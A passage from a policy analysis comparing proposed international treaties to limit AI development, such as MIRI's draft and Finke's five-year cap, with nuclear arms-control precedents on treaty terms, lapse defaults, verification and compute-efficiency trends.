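### Target dates and open conditions

In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to Scher and colleagues. The statement does not name anyone to assess either condition.

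*A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024, proposes national laws and institutions, followed by international ones. Its first measures should be able to prevent superintelligence for 20 years if governments carry them out correctly, and the plan is sometimes described as a 20-year pause. The 20 years is a standard for how strong the measures must be, and a treaty built to meet it could have a shorter or longer term.

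Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, described in Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a pause would begin only when AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, judged the risks unacceptable. States might find this easier to sign because they would give up nothing at first. But Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and once developers have trained a dangerous system, governments have to control its use as well as further training.

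| Proposal | Date | Restriction | Term | Who decides the end | Default | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 2023 | Cap of 10²⁴ operations; ban on human-level AI | None stated | A future agency, for the cap | Continues | Six months |
| *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | Measures to prevent superintelligence | Strong enough to hold for 20 years | – | – | – |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Ban on superintelligence | Until scientific consensus and public support | Not stated | Continues | – |
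| Scher and colleagues | November 2025; in conference proceedings July 2026 | Cap of 10²⁴ operations; research limits | Unlimited | United States and China, by consensus | Continues | 12 months, with surrender of chips |
| AI Futures Project | July 2026 | Pause, then supervised development | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 | – | – | – |
| Finke | July 2026 | Cap on training computation | Five years, then agreed conditions or two more years | The parties | Apparently lapses | Four months |

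The defaults in the second-to-last column would matter most if the United States and China disagreed about resuming. Suppose that after five years the United States wants to resume and China does not. Under MIRI's draft, China could keep the limits in place by withholding its consent, and the United States could lawfully escape them only by giving up its chips. Under Finke's plan, if decisions needed unanimity, the United States could reject the proposed conditions, decline the two-year extension and let the limits lapse.

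## Which lessons carry over to restrictions on AI?

The people drafting AI agreements have borrowed notice periods, review conferences and the supreme interests clause from arms control. Whether its lessons about duration also carry over depends on how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons and how fast it changes. The lessons about defaults, inspections and absent powers seem to apply more strongly to AI than they did to missiles. The lessons about majority decisions and renewal votes apply only in an altered form.

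### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) relies mainly on nuclear precedents, but it repeats three differences between nuclear weapons and AI that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison described in 2023. Private companies are building AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters, without the large physical plants that nuclear weapons need. Nuclear weapons also changed over decades, but AI may have advanced before a negotiation ends.

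Private ownership adds a step to any agreement. A president can order an air force to stay below a cap, but a government has to bind a company by law, and the company can lobby against that law. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax the limits, whether or not the danger has passed. Private ownership is not a new obstacle, however, since the Chemical Weapons Convention covers private industry and its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants.

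The civilian benefits of AI are a bigger difference. Unlike a cap on warheads, a cap on AI training may deprive civilians of new medicines and higher incomes, and the loss grows with every year the cap lasts. The NPT's drafters dealt with a similar problem by promising access to nuclear energy. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI models, but they would still lose the benefits of better ones.

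Software is also easy to copy. Replacing the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty would have required factories and taken years. A trained AI model is a set of files that a company can duplicate and an intruder can steal, and nobody can be sure that every copy has been deleted. A model trained in a short gap between two agreements would still exist after the limits returned.

Finally, AI training runs may be harder to count than missiles. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by the AI developer Anthropic, describes training runs as far easier to conceal than missile silos and notes that their inputs are general-purpose. It cites the INF Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology, but adds that such verification systems took decades to build. Fujimoto and Benz also draw on the INF Treaty, whose inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned missile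 from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm.

Those who think limits are workable reply that inspectors can count chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the supply chain is also concentrated enough for governments to track new chips. Outsiders already do some of this work. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI trends, lists in *Our latest work* an April 2026 tool showing which companies own the leading chips.

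Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for instance, a data centre's power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
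- national intelligence work.

Baker and colleagues think each of the six methods could eventually provide meaningful evidence. But they expect that a determined cheat could get around the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. The other three need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

Counting chips therefore looks realistic, but a count could miss much of what matters. SALT I's launcher count missed the warheads both sides added, and a similar gap is already opening in AI. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

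### How long is five years in AI?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic put the recent doubling time at roughly four months. After METR published new results in November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gave a figure of 3.6 months, citing The Information.

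| Period | Doublings at 196 days each | At four months each | At 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months (notice in the NPT and New START) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Four months (notice in Finke's plan) | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 12 months (notice in MIRI's draft) | 1.9 | 3 | 4.1 |
| Five years (Finke's term) | 9.3 | 15 | 20.5 |

If the length of the tasks AI systems can finish doubles every four months, it doubles 15 times in five years, three times in a 12-month notice period, and less than once in a three-month period. Faisal reports that the best systems can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Fifteen doublings would multiply that by 32,768, to tasks that take one person more than 600 years. This extrapolation suggests that governments signing a five-year limit could not know what kind of technology they would be limiting by the end, though it is not a forecast.

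The trend may also overstate progress on ordinary work. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and as of January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In the November tests, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

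Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that task lengths have grown much more slowly for real work inside OpenAI. The length of task that OpenAI's AI completed 80 per cent of the time rose far less between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, five years would bring less change than 15 doublings suggest. But even at the older rate of one doubling every 196 days, there would be about nine doublings in that time.

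A cap on training computation also weakens as developers become more efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains "effective compute", the computation used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, an unchanged cap permits 243 (3⁵) times as much effective compute after five years.

The threefold rate has some support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. But Epoch AI's article warns against confidence in any single number. It gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

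| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute under the same cap after five years |
|---|---|
| 2× (low end of the Epoch AI author's range) | 32× |
| 3× (used by Scher and colleagues) | 243× |
| 10× (the Epoch AI author's best guess) | 100,000× |
| 50× (high end of his range) | About 310 million× |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a still higher rate, but only for the decline in the minimum computation needed to match an existing level of capability. That rate matters most for a country trying to catch up.

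Researchers measured all these rates when no treaty restricted AI. MIRI's draft limits research to slow them, and a cap might slow them too. Epoch AI explains that some improvements help most in large training runs. In one experiment, a modern design needed 6.3 times less computation than an older one in small runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times as large. Developers who could not train large models would miss some of these gains.

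Existing AI systems could have the opposite effect by helping with research. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Both figures are very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report. An agreement that capped training but did not restrict research would let companies keep using existing AI systems in this way.

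Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That is about two years of average progress at once, and negotiators could not have planned for it.

### Revising a limit and deciding whether to have one

Governments would need to revise an AI limit often, perhaps every year, but decide much less often whether to have a limit at all. A fixed term can make them do both at once, and shortening the term to keep up with the technology creates more occasions for the whole agreement to lapse.

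Suppose one renewal in ten fails for unrelated reasons. A one-year agreement would need four renewals to last five years, so its chance of lasting that long would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. A five-year agreement with a yearly review of the cap would need no renewals, and if a review failed, the old cap would stay in place.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, separates these decisions. It has no end date, and if consensus fails, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on listed chemicals for every party. MIRI's draft also has unlimited duration and thresholds that can change after it enters into force. Finke's five-year term gives the parties time to write conditions for raising the cap, but he does not propose lowering it in the meantime.

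If a yearly review ends without agreement, keeping the old cap is a poor default, because a fixed cap restricts less as training becomes more efficient. The parties could instead agree that the cap falls by two-thirds each year unless they choose another figure, which would offset a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. But MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ operations would then drop to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, below the level at which monitoring of training begins under its draft. At the same rate, the largest group of chips that owners could keep outside monitored facilities would shrink from the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s to less than one within three years.

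Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. If efficiency kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor those computers. Frequent revision can therefore keep a cap useful for a few years, but not much longer unless research also slows.

### The five lessons

| Candidate lesson | Case for it | Strongest counter-case | Does it hold for AI? |
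|---|---|---|---|
| The default at the end of a term matters | New START, which almost lapsed in 2021 | SALT I, whose limits outlasted it | Yes, more strongly |
| One majority decision that binds all parties differs from consent by each | The NPT decision of 1995 | North Korea's exit from the NPT | Mainly for smaller states |
| Inspections can end before the limits or with them | New START and START I | Russia's apparent restraint without inspections | Yes, more strongly |
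| A renewal vote gives leverage only if lapse is a credible threat | Non-nuclear states' need for the NPT | Promises made in 1995 to win permanence | Yes, but it helps different states |
| A major power outside a treaty weakens support for it | China and the INF Treaty | The NPT's first two decades | Yes, and sooner |

Whether limits lapse or continue by default matters more for AI than it did for missiles. The SALT limits are the best evidence that a lapse need not do harm, but each government could watch the other's launchers by satellite, and new launchers took a long time to build. By contrast, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, working at half its rated speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the cap in MIRI's draft, in about 23 days. If the chips were already in place when the limits lapsed, another government might learn of the training run only after it had finished.

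Majority decisions are less useful for AI. In 1995 a majority could make the NPT permanent even for governments that opposed the change, but North Korea later showed that a legal bond may not keep a state in a treaty. Most advanced AI development takes place in the United States and China, and neither is likely to let a majority of other states decide whether it may resume that work. Under MIRI's draft, other members would have less influence than the non-nuclear states had in 1995. A collective decision could still spare dozens of smaller states from having to ratify each extension separately.

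After New START's inspections stopped, American officials could still judge Russia's forces from satellites and other intelligence. Satellite pictures may reveal a data centre, but they don't show what its chips are computing. An AI limit would therefore lose more of its value than a nuclear limit if inspections stopped. The INF Treaty combined a permanent ban with 13 years of inspections. AI negotiators have reason to do the opposite and let chip registers and inspections continue if the cap ends, so that each government can still see what the other is doing.

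The non-nuclear states needed the NPT too much to threaten to end it, but in 1995 they could refuse to make it permanent. If an AI treaty had to be renewed, the government most able to threaten to let it lapse would be the one that feared AI least or expected to win a race. That government could demand a concession at every renewal. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone could hardly make the same threat. Countries without advanced AI would have little leverage either way, unless they controlled something the others needed, such as equipment for making chips.

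China's missiles gave the United States a reason to leave the INF Treaty. Yet the NPT survived even though China and France stayed out until 1992, partly because many members mainly wanted their neighbours to stay non-nuclear. An AI limit would be closer to the INF Treaty, because countries that accepted the limit would worry that an outsider might overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere might need a couple of years to catch up. Either could happen well within a five-year term. Members could delay an outsider by refusing to sell it chips, whereas the United States and Russia had no such option against China's missile force.

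### One five-year limit with two defaults

Suppose the United States and China agree on a cap that takes effect on 1 January 2028, with yearly cuts, restrictions on research and inspectors in large data centres. Either can withdraw on 12 months' notice without giving up its chips. In one version, the agreement lapses on 31 December 2032 unless both extend it. In the other, it continues after that date until both agree to end it.

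| What the two governments want at the end of 2032 | Lapse by default | Continuation by default |
|---|---|---|
| Both want to keep the limit | They have to agree on an extension in time | It continues |
| Both want to end it | It ends | They agree to end it |
| Only one wants to keep it | It ends on the date | The other has to stay or give 12 months' notice |
| Neither is sure | It ends unless they agree on more time | It continues while they look for evidence |

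The default would make the most difference when the governments disagreed or were unsure. It would also affect companies' preparations. If the limit had a known end date, they could buy chips and prepare large training runs for January 2033, much as Congress prepared for changes to submarine tubes before New START expired. If the limit continued by default, they would have no such date to plan for.

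Whether the limit should lapse or continue by default depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Assume an even chance that the world still needs the limit at the end of 2032. Assume also that an extension fails one time in five when the limit is needed, and that one government blocks the decision to end it half the time when it isn't. Lapse by default would then end a necessary limit in 10 per cent of all cases, while continuation by default would preserve an unnecessary one in 25 per cent. Continuation is the better choice if a mistaken lapse does more than two and a half times as much harm as a mistaken continuation.

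Someone who thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction will readily accept that ratio. But if the chance that the limit is still needed is only one in ten, the two figures become 2 and 45 per cent. A mistaken lapse would then have to be more than 22 times as harmful as a mistaken continuation to justify keeping the limit. Governments worried enough to sign such an agreement would probably be closer to the first view. They could also correct a mistaken continuation a year later, while they might never recover every copy of a dangerous model trained after a lapse. But if a government kept refusing to end the limit, the lost benefits could become very large.

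A government that doubts the danger may sign a five-year agreement but refuse one with no end date, as Koremenos's insurance argument predicts. It would accept continuation by default only if it could actually use its right to leave. MIRI's rule that a departing state must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters would remove most of that reassurance. Requiring only a year's notice would let it leave and still give the other side time to respond.

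The parties could also choose different defaults for different parts of the agreement. The cap might lapse after five years, while chip registration and inspections continued until both governments agreed to end them. If one government then started a large training run in January 2033, inspectors could report it while it was under way. The other government could then propose a new cap before deciding whether to start its own run.
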